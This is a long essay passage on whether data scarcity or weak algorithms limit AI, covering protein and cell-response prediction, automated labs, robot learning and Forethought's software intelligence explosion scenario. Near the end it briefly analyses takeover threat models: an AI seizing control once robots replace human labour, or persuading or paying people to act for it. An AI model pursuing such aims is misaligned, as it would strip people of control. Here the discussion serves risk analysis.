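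Forcing a model to reason in the user's language hurts performance mainly in languages with little text. The largest version of s1 dropped from an average of 91.2 to 90.5 per cent in seven high-resource languages, but from 80.8 to 73.4 in Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found a similar pattern in reasoning that models do without writing it out, which was strong on easy problems in well-resourced languages and weak in other languages.

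Some developers accept lower accuracy to have a model reason in the user's language, because a person who reads only Greek can't check an argument written in English. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* takes this position and treats the Greek reasoning as the product. English reasoning also may not be the best template for every language. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) compared the reasoning of four models in ten languages and found that features associated with correct answers in one language sometimes went with wrong answers in another.

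Supplying the facts doesn't remove the reading problem either. When da Silva and Eicher gave models a passage containing the answer, changing the passage's language most often turned a correct answer into an incomplete one. The models understood the passage in general but missed some details.

Games come closer to testing reasoning without vocabulary, because the board and the legal moves are the same in every language. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had three small models play against themselves in six games, giving each side its instructions in one of eight languages. They scored each language by its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of games. If skill didn't depend on language, every score would be close to zero.

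English was the strongest language on average for all three models, and Hebrew was among the weakest. Gemma 4 scored −0.22 at noughts and crosses with German instructions and +0.25 with English ones. When it read the German instructions but reasoned in English, it scored +0.20. Gemma 4 therefore played worse mainly because it was reasoning in German. A shortage of text or poor comprehension explains little of the loss, since German has plenty of text and the model could clearly read it. Changing the reasoning language helped much less in a simple form of poker. Some defeats may also have come from badly formatted moves, since a player lost at once if it failed to correct an illegal move.

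The results for Nim are harder to classify as either reasoning or facts. Players take turns removing objects from piles, and mathematicians have long known a strategy that wins from most positions. Two of the models often mentioned this strategy in English but rarely in Arabic or Hebrew. Most of those rare mentions came from games in which the model had switched to the Latin alphabet partway through its reasoning. The strategy is a method of reasoning, but the models had to recall it, and did so about as unreliably as they would a fact.

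Simple operations such as addition may cross languages well because they are common in every language's text, while a specialised method that appears mostly in English training text may remain hard for the model to use in other languages. If so, much of what people call general reasoning is also stored knowledge that is repeated very widely. To test this, researchers could adapt the experiment with invented facts by inventing a method of calculation, explaining it in only one language during pretraining, and checking whether the model can apply it in another. If the method crossed much better than the invented facts did, that would be strong evidence that models learn reasoning in a more general form than facts.

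## Where does scarce data hold back AI in experimental science?

In experimental science, much of the missing knowledge doesn't exist until somebody runs an experiment, whereas a model that knows little Swahili could learn more from existing books. Fields also differ greatly in how many standardized results they have collected, so comparing them is another way to test the knowledge view. AI's greatest success in biology has been predicting the shapes of proteins, where it could learn from a large public archive. It has had much more trouble predicting how cells respond to change, where suitable data are scarcer.

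### What did AlphaFold learn from?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1971 researchers have deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held roughly 170,000 structures by 2020. That year DeepMind entered its neural network AlphaFold 2 in a blind competition, where it predicted most of the shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them.

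*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* reports that the network could reach high accuracy when trained only on the archive's structures. DeepMind then used it to predict the shapes of about 350,000 other proteins, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained the same design from scratch on a mixture of predicted and real structures. According to *AlphaFold2 in biomedical research*, predictions made up 75 per cent of the mixture. This synthetic data improved accuracy considerably, but the first network could produce it only because it had learned from real structures.

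AlphaFold 2 also uses the sequences of related proteins in other species, which it finds by searching databases of billions of sequences. Suppose that, across these relatives, the amino acid at position 85 is unusually small whenever the one at position 20 is unusually large. The two probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to leave room for the other. Accuracy drops substantially when there are fewer than about 30 relatives to compare. Reading a sequence costs far less than determining a structure, so sequence data is plentiful, and using it reduced the need for scarce structure data.

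All of this fits the knowledge view, but the improvement from the first AlphaFold to AlphaFold 2 fits the algorithm view. The first version scored a median of about 59 out of 100 on the hardest proteins in the 2018 competition, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 two years later. The competition used different proteins each time, but the archive had grown by less than a fifth, and the first version had also used evolutionary data, so most of the improvement must have come from the method.

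AlphaFold 2 keeps track of every pair of amino acids and repeatedly compares them in groups of three, since the distances from A to B and from B to C limit the distance from A to C. This helps it with some basic geometry, much as built-in symmetries help networks that predict the forces between atoms. *Starting at Go* recounts how DeepMind removed parts of the design to see what each contributed. Many parts helped, and their effects roughly added up. Yudkowsky could point to how much the architecture mattered, and Hanson to how many useful pieces it contained.

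Other researchers have since reproduced the result. *OpenProteinSet* describes OpenFold, a copy of AlphaFold 2 trained on open data, which scored 73.8 on 90 test structures against 74.6 for the original, a difference well within the margin of error. However, OpenFold used AlphaFold 2's predictions for its synthetic data. When the OpenFold team trained the network on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual number, it was almost as accurate. So the design needed far fewer structures than the archive contained. But it still relied on the sequences of related proteins, and the archive didn't reach 10,000 structures until the late 1990s.

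### Why are cells harder to predict?

Most proteins have one main shape, whereas a cell's response to losing a gene depends on the cell's type, its condition and the activity of its other genes. People have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, so testing every pair in just one cell type would take about 200 million experiments.

Biologists often measure how a cell responds by counting the RNA molecules it has copied from each gene, called the gene's expression. They can use CRISPR to perturb a chosen gene, which means raising or lowering its activity, and see how the expression of thousands of other genes changes. Several groups have pretrained neural networks on expression data from millions of unperturbed cells, hoping to predict the results of perturbations that nobody has tried.

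Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five of these pretrained models and two other deep-learning models with some deliberately simple methods. Their first test used a line of leukaemia cells in which other researchers had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. They trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then asked for predictions of the other pairs. One of the simple methods just added the two single effects together:

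ŷ_AB = y_A + y_B − y_0

Here y_0 is a gene's expression in untreated cells, y_A and y_B are its expression after perturbing gene A or gene B alone, and ŷ_AB is its predicted expression after perturbing both, all on a logarithmic scale. If the values are 5 in untreated cells, 6 after perturbing A and 4.5 after perturbing B, the prediction is 6 + 4.5 − 5 = 5.5. The formula uses no data on pairs, yet every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error than the formula did.

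Biologists are often most interested in the exceptions, where perturbing two genes together does something that the sum of their separate effects doesn't predict. About 4 per cent of the measurements were such exceptions. None of the models was better at finding them than a method that always predicted no change from untreated cells. Three of the models gave the same prediction for most genes regardless of what the researchers had perturbed.

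The second test covered genes that were not perturbed in the training data. No deep-learning model consistently beat either a small linear model or the average of all the training responses. An average can do fairly well because many different genes, when disabled, put a cell under similar stress. *Systema* reports similar results for three deep-learning models on ten datasets.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then gave their linear model information from different sources. Information the pretrained models had learned from undisturbed cells helped only slightly more than random numbers. Data from perturbing a different line of cells helped much more, and the linear model that used it consistently beat all the others. This is good evidence of a gap in coverage. Two genes may be active together because one switches on the other, or because a third gene controls both. Researchers usually can't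 tell these cases apart by measuring undisturbed cells, but they can by disabling one of the genes. But all four datasets came from cancer cells, so the result may not hold for every kind of cell.

Data on undisturbed cells can be very useful for other tasks. In *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues describe a model trained on DNA sequences and large collections of such data. It predicts how small differences in DNA affect gene activity in particular cell types. When the model had to be right 90 per cent of the time, it found twice as many of the differences that affect gene activity as earlier models did.

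### What did larger datasets change in 2026?

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, has run an annual competition in predicting how cells respond to perturbations since 2025. According to its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the institute measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells after lowering the activity of 300 genes, one at a time. It gave competitors some of the results and asked them to predict the others. More than 1,200 teams took part, and almost all their models had a larger average error than a baseline that always predicted the average cell. The best entries combined neural networks with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data. One of the three scoring measures turned out to reward predictions of larger changes, even when they were too large.

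The second competition was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a test on types of cell for which competitors received only measurements of the undisturbed cells and a list of genes, with no perturbation data. They could train on any other data they had. According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the top five teams all started from real experiments on other cells and adjusted the results to the new ones. Such experiments already covered nearly all of the 300 test genes.

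| Team | Main data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Illumina, a maker of DNA sequencing machines | Its own collection, covering more than 200 lines of cells | 0.440 |
| FlowState, two independent researchers | 222 public datasets, covering 86 kinds of cell or condition | 0.335 |
| Xaira Therapeutics, a drug company | Private and outside data on more than 37 million cells | 0.326 |

Illumina won by 0.105 points, while the next six teams were within 0.02 of each other. Illumina (2026) credits the win to its data collection, the Billion Cell Atlas, but it also sells the machines that produce such data. A lead that large suggests the data mattered, but Illumina also weighted some earlier experiments more heavily than others, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of the atlas.

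FlowState came second without a laboratory or a pretrained model. Its two members spent much of their effort cleaning public data, because laboratories had used different methods and even different names for the same genes. The cleaner data evidently helped them about as much as private data and a large pretrained model helped Xaira.

None of the leading models was good at predicting what is distinctive about a particular type of cell. When Arc compared how two types of cell responded to losing the same gene, the ten best models in an earlier round predicted a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, but the real figure was 0.55. The models also predicted too many effects. In that round, Illumina's model typically listed about 500 significantly changed genes, while experiments found 22 to 44. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that present models add little to looking up the measurement in another line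 of cells. A larger atlas provides more measurements to look up, but models must still predict how a new cell will differ from them.

Stronger evidence of progress came on 1 December 2026 in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026), which describes a language model trained on 564 million cell measurements and further trained on 15,905 perturbations. Across 32 tests, CellGemma recovered an average of 49 per cent of the signal that a model could recover given the noise in the data. Predicting the average response recovered 33 per cent, and the best earlier model that covered as wide a range of perturbations recovered 31 per cent.

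CellGemma also used a different method. Wang and colleagues trained it to predict how each response differs from the average, so that it would not spend most of its training learning the average itself. To find out how much of the improvement came from the added data, they would need to train the same design on a small dataset. The model has already helped the team screen 15,000 compounds for any that would make thyroid cancer cells easier for immune cells to recognise. In laboratory tests, some of the compounds it picked helped immune cells kill the cancer cells, though the effect varied between cell lines.

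### How many predicted materials are real?

Materials science has many predictions but few confirmed results. In 2023 Google DeepMind used its GNoME model to predict about 381,000 new stable crystals. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them, or about 0.2 per cent. "Stable" here means that, according to a calculation, the crystal would not lower its energy by separating into other compounds. The calculation doesn't show how to make the crystal or whether it would be useful.

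The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, tries to close this gap with robots that mix powders, heat them and identify the products from how they scatter X-rays. In 2023 its developers reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 compounds it attempted, most of which they described as new. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues re-examined the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They found that the software had often assumed the atoms were neatly ordered when different metals were probably mixed at random, and that chemists already knew many of the mixed versions.

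Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the measurements better but defended the laboratory's ability to make compounds by itself. The two sides disagreed mainly about what the robots had made. Better analysis of the existing measurements could settle at least part of that disagreement, but more predictions or faster robots would not have settled it.

### What do laboratories leave out of their records?

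Some of the knowledge experiments require is tacit, meaning practitioners have it but don't write it down. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that none had succeeded from published papers alone, and that those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Even the builders did not always know which details mattered. One important detail was the length of a wire, which some had copied without knowing why.

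A model trained on papers has the same problem as those laboratories. It can read that a chemist "added the solution slowly" without learning how slowly, or what the mixture looks like when something has gone wrong. Video and sensor data could capture some of this, but only if someone thinks to record the details that matter.

Failed experiments are also missing, because journals mostly publish successes. If every published recipe for a reaction uses a temperature of 80 degrees, a model can't tell whether 60 degrees fails or nobody has tried it. Chemists at Haverford College in Pennsylvania dealt with this in 2016 by training a model on nearly 4,000 reactions already recorded in their laboratory notebooks, including many failures. When they used the model to choose conditions for making new crystals, 89 per cent of the attempts succeeded, compared with 78 per cent when chemists relied on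 their own judgement.

### A laboratory directed by a language model

An automated laboratory can record its failures and use them to improve later experiments. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report a collaboration between OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks that aimed to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply. They used cell-free protein synthesis, in which the contents of broken-up bacteria produce a protein in a tube.

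GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts, and software checked that the laboratory could carry out each design. Robots then filled plates that had hundreds of tiny wells and, about 20 hours later, measured how brightly each well glowed. GPT-5 wrote notes on the results and designed the next batch. It had designed the first batch using only its general knowledge of biochemistry.

The laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the $698 that another team had reported. The cost per gram fell because the yield rose by 27 per cent, to 3.04 grams a litre, and each litre of the new mixture cost about 23 per cent less.

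Before GPT-5 saw the other team's paper, it suggested several of the ingredients behind that team's savings, such as ribose and potassium phosphate. But people also made changes after the third round. They improved the bacterial extract, switched to a different piece of DNA carrying the protein's gene, and gave GPT-5 internet access, the other team's paper and more detailed measurements. Results improved sharply in the next round, and there is no way to tell how much each change contributed. Since the $698 figure came from another laboratory, the extract and the DNA may also explain part of the 40 per cent saving.

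Noise was a problem from the start. Each mixture went into four wells, and in early tests the yields in those wells often varied by more than 40 per cent of their average. The uncertainty in an average of n measurements is:

SE = s/√n

SE is the standard error and s is the typical variation between single measurements. With s at 40 per cent, the average of four wells is uncertain by 20 per cent, too much to detect a 10 per cent improvement. After GPT-5 pointed out the problem in its notes, staff diluted some ingredients so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solid particles. This reduced the typical variation to 17 per cent and the uncertainty to 8.5 per cent. Without these changes, which drew on the staff's practical skill, the laboratory would have needed about 22 wells for each mixture instead of four to get the same precision.

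The small wells were also an imperfect guide to yields in larger tubes, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. Of six of the best mixtures listed by Smith and colleagues, the one that made the cheapest protein in tubes had the lowest yield in the small wells. A system that learned only from the wells could have discarded it.

### What is holding these fields back?

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), which announced the Ginkgo project, describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science. The project supports this, since GPT-5 could revise its ideas only five times in six months, far less often than a model with a proof checker can, though each time it had thousands of new results. Feedback is slower still in medicine, where a drug may take years to reach patients and, as Wang and colleagues note, more than 90 per cent of candidates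 fail. A model that reasoned better could choose more informative experiments and so need fewer rounds, but it would still have to wait to see how a patient's disease progressed.

A shortage of the right data is probably a larger obstacle to predicting how cells respond to perturbations than weak algorithms are. The results from Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues support this, as does *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026), which describes a linear method that learns the effect of each perturbation across several cell lines. The method beat three deep-learning models at predicting responses in a cell line for which it had no perturbation data. If weak algorithms were the main problem, such a simple method should not have done so well.

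Better algorithms could still get more from the existing data. *The Delta Gap* (2026) tested a method that predicts the effect of a new perturbation from the measured effects of similar ones. The method scored 0.211 when a neural network chose the similar perturbations and 0.592 when the choice was based on the new perturbation's true effect. The data therefore contained closer matches than the network found. The higher score is somewhat inflated, because choosing matches this way also picks some that are similar only by chance.

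Several groups have also beaten simple methods by designing better models. *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) reports a model that beat them in every setting tested, and *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) reports similar success after building in assumptions about how perturbations work. Results depend heavily on the measure used. In *STRAND* (2026), a linear method was no better than chance at telling one perturbation's effects from another's, while the new model was clearly better. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that it is too early to say whether pretrained models are better than simple ones at this task.

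Noise limits any model's measured performance. If two repeats of an experiment correlate at r and their errors are independent, even a perfect prediction of the true effect can correlate with either one at only about √r, or 0.6 when r is 0.36. Wang and colleagues say that repeats often agree only modestly, especially when a perturbation has a weak effect. Some errors are systematic, and more repeats won't remove them. The biotechnology company Turbine reports in *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026) that correcting for differences in the number of cells measured improved both its estimates of the effects and the models trained on them, without new experiments.

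Even perfect measurements of RNA would miss much of what happens in a cell. ekernf01 (2025) points out in *A recap of virtual cell releases circa June 2025* that such data don't measure most of the ways a cell controls its genes. For example, a cell can switch a protein on or off by attaching a small chemical group to it, without immediately changing the amount of any RNA. Two cells with identical RNA data may therefore respond differently to the same drug. No learning algorithm could predict the difference from those data alone, though a good one might detect that something was missing and propose measuring it.

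Ginkgo could compare the value of data and reasoning directly by giving its laboratory to GPT-5, to a stronger language model and to a conventional optimisation program, and letting each test the same number of mixtures. If the stronger model reached $422 a gram after a tenth as many tests, weak reasoning would have been a major obstacle. If all three needed about the same number, progress would depend mainly on how quickly and accurately the laboratory could run experiments. For cells, Illumina could let FlowState train its model on the Billion Cell Atlas and measure how much of the 0.105-point gap disappears.

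## Would a better learning algorithm make the missing data unnecessary?

People learn physical skills from far less experience than robots do, so a better learning algorithm might work without most of the missing recordings. Erdil supports this idea by estimating how much computation a brain performs. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second on average. If one firing is equivalent to about one multiplication and addition, the brain performs 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for roughly a billion seconds, so their brain has performed 10^23 to 10^25 operations in total.

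GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, and Grok 4 about 5 × 10^26. The largest language models train on over a hundred thousand times as many words as a person hears in 20 years. Erdil concluded in December 2024 that the brain must have better algorithms, because AI systems had at least as much computation and far more data but were less capable overall. AI has since overtaken people in parts of mathematics, so the argument now applies mainly to fields where AI still lags.

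The comparison is less clear for robots because training π0.5 took fewer operations than even the lowest estimate for a brain. Some of the robots' disadvantage could therefore come from too little computation.

Erdil's other argument is that the genome is too small to hold what an adult's brain has learned. He puts the genome at about 400 megabytes, while storing one byte for each synapse would take 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. He concludes that people must acquire most of their skills during their lives. Erdil adds that a person's genome compresses to about 4 megabytes, because human DNA is nearly identical from one person to the next. But those 4 megabytes only describe how one person differs from others, and leave out the shared DNA, which contains whatever evolution gave everyone.

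### What do people start with?

A few hundred megabytes can still hold a lot of useful guidance. By Erdil's conversion, even the 75 megabytes that Yudkowsky allowed for working DNA would hold as much as 19 million words of English. The genome might make a baby expect objects to be solid, or tighten its grip when something slips. A learner with the right expectations needs fewer examples, just as a network with the symmetries of physics built in needs less data about molecules. If people learn to handle objects quickly because of such expectations, a general learning algorithm would not be enough, and AI developers would have to discover the expectations too.

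People learn algebra and chess from much less practice than AI systems typically need, even though both skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. This is good evidence that human learning is efficient in general. Handling objects is a much older skill, so it is harder to tell how much of human dexterity comes from general learning and how much from evolved preparation for that skill.

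It is also debatable whether people learn from little data. If each of the 17,000 pressure receptors in one hand supplied ten readings a second, a 20-year-old would have received about 70 trillion readings while awake, comparable to the number of tokens in a large language model's training data. Most of these readings would be repetitive, but so are most frames of a robot's video.

Culture helps people too. A teacher chooses suitable examples and corrects mistakes before they become habits, much as Hanson said parents do for a baby. But language models are trained on far more of human written culture than any person reads, so culture can't explain why people learn more efficiently from text. It might explain more of their advantage in crafts and laboratory work, where much knowledge is tacit.

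Humans show that a physical system with a compact starting design can learn a wide range of skills from one lifetime's experience. No one knows how hard it would be to find such a design, or how much of it is specific to the physical world.

### Forethought's plan

Forethought expects AI to search for better learning methods. Its scenario begins when an AI company's systems could make as much research progress without people as its researchers could without recent AI. People and AI together might then progress about ten times as fast as people alone. They could search inside a data centre, because they can test any number of methods on the same dataset. If each improvement made the AI a better researcher, improvements would come faster and faster. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion.

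AI researchers might find training algorithms that learn more from each example. They might also improve in-context learning, which already needs much less data than training does, or have AI turn a few real recordings into a large amount of synthetic practice. If none of these made neural networks learn efficiently enough, a huge number of AI researchers could search for a different kind of learner.

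Such a method would come from work on code and mathematics, but Forethought argues that it could still help with plumbing, because learning algorithms generalise well even though trained networks generalise badly. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the same algorithm, AlphaZero, learned both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text and later found that it also worked for images, sound and robots. The human brain evolved among hunters on the savanna and can learn string theory. Companies could also check for this kind of transfer during development. They might take a method developed on programming problems and test it on World of Warcraft and obscure accounting software, then on a few physical tasks.

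These examples show that one algorithm can work in many fields, but not that it will need little data in all of them. The transformer transferred to robots, but the robots still needed hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings. The human example also differs from Forethought's plan, because evolution shaped brains in the physical world and people later applied them to abstract subjects, while the new method would have to go from abstract subjects to the physical world.

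Once the method exists, AI still needs to learn each job. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each occupation could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would provide over 300 years of work experience. At 40 hours a week, that is about 700,000 hours per occupation, more than all of GEN-1's pretraining data. If an apprentice needs three years to learn a trade, the AI could need a hundred times as much experience and still have enough. So the plan would work even if AI never learned as efficiently as people. However, cameras don't record touch, and more hours of video wouldn't supply that missing data.

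Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion. Companies might refuse to hand over recordings of their staff, but they could sell the data at a high price, or have an AI trained on it that no competitor could use.

### What could slow the plan down?

Forethought accepts that a shortage of data might delay the start. Good text is already scarce enough to reduce the benefit of larger pretraining runs, and little data shows how experienced researchers choose which ideas to pursue. Reinforcement learning on one kind of task also seems to help only somewhat with others. If that continues, developers may have to build training tasks for nearly every part of AI research.

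Inefficient learning would cause another problem once AI began to make discoveries. Today's models understand the transformer well because they have read millions of articles, discussions and programs about it. When AI invents an equally important technique, there will be no such collection, and a model that learns inefficiently won't master the technique from a few papers. Forethought calls this the paradigm tax. AI could write many examples itself, but that would take time and computing power.

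Data quality might also become harder to improve. Companies can now pay experts to demonstrate their work or have a model rebuild software that people have already written. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples than any that exist. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data quality that developers can easily get from people. Reinforcement learning can already exceed this ceiling in some areas, but Forethought expects progress beyond it to be harder.

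Forethought argues that these obstacles would delay an explosion without stopping it. Suppose the first major improvement takes t months and each later one takes a fraction q of the time that the one before it took. The total time is:

T = t/(1 − q)

If the first step takes 12 months and each later step takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, the total is 60 months. If every step takes 50 per cent longer, the total rises to 90 months, but each step is still shorter than the last. Forethought would be surprised if the obstacles more than doubled the time needed.

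This depends on the paradigm tax staying about the same. If each new technique were 25 per cent harder to master than the one before, that would cancel the speed-up, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. New techniques often build on other recent ones, so the tax could grow like this for a while. Forethought replies that AI would eventually learn efficiently enough to master new ideas without many examples, and the tax would then disappear.

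### Could general models bypass robot data?

Amelia Michael makes a similar argument about the most capable general models, which robotics companies don't currently depend on much. A sufficiently capable model might control a robot directly, or make the decisions while smaller policies handled balance and movement. It might also build a much more accurate simulator, work out which movements and forces produced the motion in existing video, or invent a better way of training robots. A robotics company could then train a very capable policy soon after the model's release, without first collecting much new data. Forecasts based on the growth of robot datasets would not account for this possibility.

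Michael doesn't treat this outcome as certain. Progress may need more real-world data. Companies may also build very capable robots simply by collecting that data, in which case they wouldn't need the shortcut.

GPT-6 Astra's results fit part of this account. Without any robot training, it outscored specialised policies on average, though not on tasks that required precision. A better simulator would have limits too. A very capable model could probably estimate a box's weight from video, but it can't work out the friction of a material that nobody has measured or filmed.

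### Details and physical tests

Hanson's emphasis on details suggests, against both Forethought and Michael, that even an excellent learner has to get the details of each job from somewhere. Forethought largely accepts this, since its plan includes recording every occupation. The disagreement is therefore about how long it takes to collect the details. Four months might be enough for a common trade, but not for the side effects of a new drug that appear only after years, however well the AI learned.

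Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* adds that physical tests are expensive. A company can test a change to an AI researcher on a computer, but it needs robots to test a change to a robot. This makes it risky to assume that robot learning will improve as fast as language models have.

For software, the amount of physical testing may be manageable. Suppose AI proposes 100 learning methods that all use the same recordings, and each resulting policy needs 1,000 one-minute trials. A hundred robots could run all the trials in about 17 hours. People would have to reset the scenes and repair the robots, but a large company could afford that. If simulated tests ruled out most of the bad ideas first, physical testing would slow the search for a better method by weeks rather than years.

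Hardware is a bigger obstacle. According to Inference Magazine, an average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can carry 9 and the Shadow Dexterous Hand can carry 4. ARIA, a British government research agency, is funding new materials that detect touch or contract like muscles. AI could suggest designs for them, but someone would still have to make a prototype and test whether it survives a month of heavy use.

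One reader of the essay objected that people can operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot well after a few hours of practice, so a superintelligent AI should be able to do the same with existing robots. The remote-control tests described earlier support this, at least for slow work on everyday tasks. Many household jobs may therefore not require better hardware, but jobs that need strong or sensitive hands would.

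### Is progress in software really progress in algorithms?

Forethought's plan relies on AI software continuing to improve quickly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the pretraining losses of the company's models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were more capable than any before them. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

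Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate of progress. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability and related it to computation:

C = k·ln F + b

C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k sets how much capability rises with computation, and b represents the quality of the training recipe. The estimate of k, 0.168, is the average across three families of Llama models, each of which Meta had trained in several sizes with one recipe. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This factor is very uncertain. The three families taken separately give values from 4 to 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

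A new method might train a robot policy with a sixth of the computation and still need every recording. In image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes more than three quarters of algorithmic progress to better use of computation and a minority to better use of data. The split for language models is unclear. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho writes that he and his co-authors once found that most of the progress came from better use of data, but that small changes to the analysis could reverse the result.

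The sixfold figure also includes improvements in data, because a "recipe" includes both algorithms and data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that few recent algorithmic changes had a large effect, and that even the most important one, reinforcement learning with answers a computer can check, depends heavily on good datasets. Ho finds this argument plausible in his essay for Epoch AI. His best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold each year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, even though the two designs are fairly similar.

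*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a direct test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose a typical public dataset and a typical published method (the network's design and training procedure), then trained models with different combinations of the two. With a budget of 10^19 operations, replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while updating the method reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

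Better content helped more than better architecture, but this supports Hanson less than it first appears to, because most of the datasets were different selections from the same web archive. The improvement came largely from better filtering, for example with programs trained to predict which pages would help a model. Such filtering makes better use of existing knowledge, and AI researchers could probably automate much of it. It would help robots less, because there is no comparable archive of touch and motor commands to filter.

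The experiment used less than a millionth of the computation used to train a leading model. Large models can absorb more low-quality text, so filtering may matter less to them, and many design improvements were valuable because they made larger training runs possible. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same pretraining loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

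### How suddenly could AI gain physical abilities?

If AI found a learning algorithm that needed little data in any field, robots could go from clumsy to skilled within about a year of AI research being automated. People then could not tell from robots' clumsiness how soon skilled ones might appear. This would strengthen arguments for catastrophic risk that depend on a sudden change. An AI system that tried to take control from people would normally still need them to run power stations and build computer chips, but capable robots might soon be able to do that work instead.

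A strict knowledge bottleneck would make the change slower and easier to see, since governments could watch companies gather data for one occupation after another. AI would also depend on human workers for longer, which would make a sudden takeover less likely. The bottleneck would be less reassuring about dangers that require little dexterity, such as cyberattacks or an AI that persuades or pays people to do physical work for it.

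The evidence fits an uneven change better than either of these. Work that existing robots can physically do, and that companies can easily record, could change quickly after a breakthrough in learning algorithms. Progress on jobs that need better robot hands would have to wait for hardware, and progress in medicine would still have to wait for clinical trial results.

How soon any of this might start depends on whether AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. Epoch AI describes a common model in which doubling the total research effort so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without more computing power, and if it is below 1, progress gradually slows. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

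Some of the measured progress may also depend on larger training runs. Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs, an older type of network, at 10^15 operations, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Much of the apparent improvement in software could therefore come from developers spending more on computation, which they couldn't do quickly enough during a software intelligence explosion lasting a few months. Forethought agrees that this could prevent such an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the effect is probably small, because AI companies seem to measure their progress every few months, and their training runs grow little in that time.

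AI research has already become faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on access to confidential information, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to AP (2026). METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026) calculates in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the share falls below half if one counts the extra computing power that Anthropic would have bought for experiments. Cotra and Denain (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. But that loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, so it is weak evidence about how much data a robot would need.

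Several writers expect slower change. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho thinks a runaway acceleration is somewhat unlikely because of the need for computing power, though he gives about a 15 per cent chance that software could become 100,000 times as efficient in a single year. Inference Magazine expects AI to change everything, but not overnight. One of its readers imagines that superintelligent AI would at first need people to build factories and run experiments, and that this work would gradually speed up until it no longer needed them.

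Governments may have trouble telling which of these futures is coming. 机器之心 notes that laws in California and New York set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 training operations, which most of the 2026 Claude models did not reach. A much more sample-efficient learner might not reach it either. To detect such a learner, governments could require developers to report how many examples their newest models need to learn an unfamiliar physical task.
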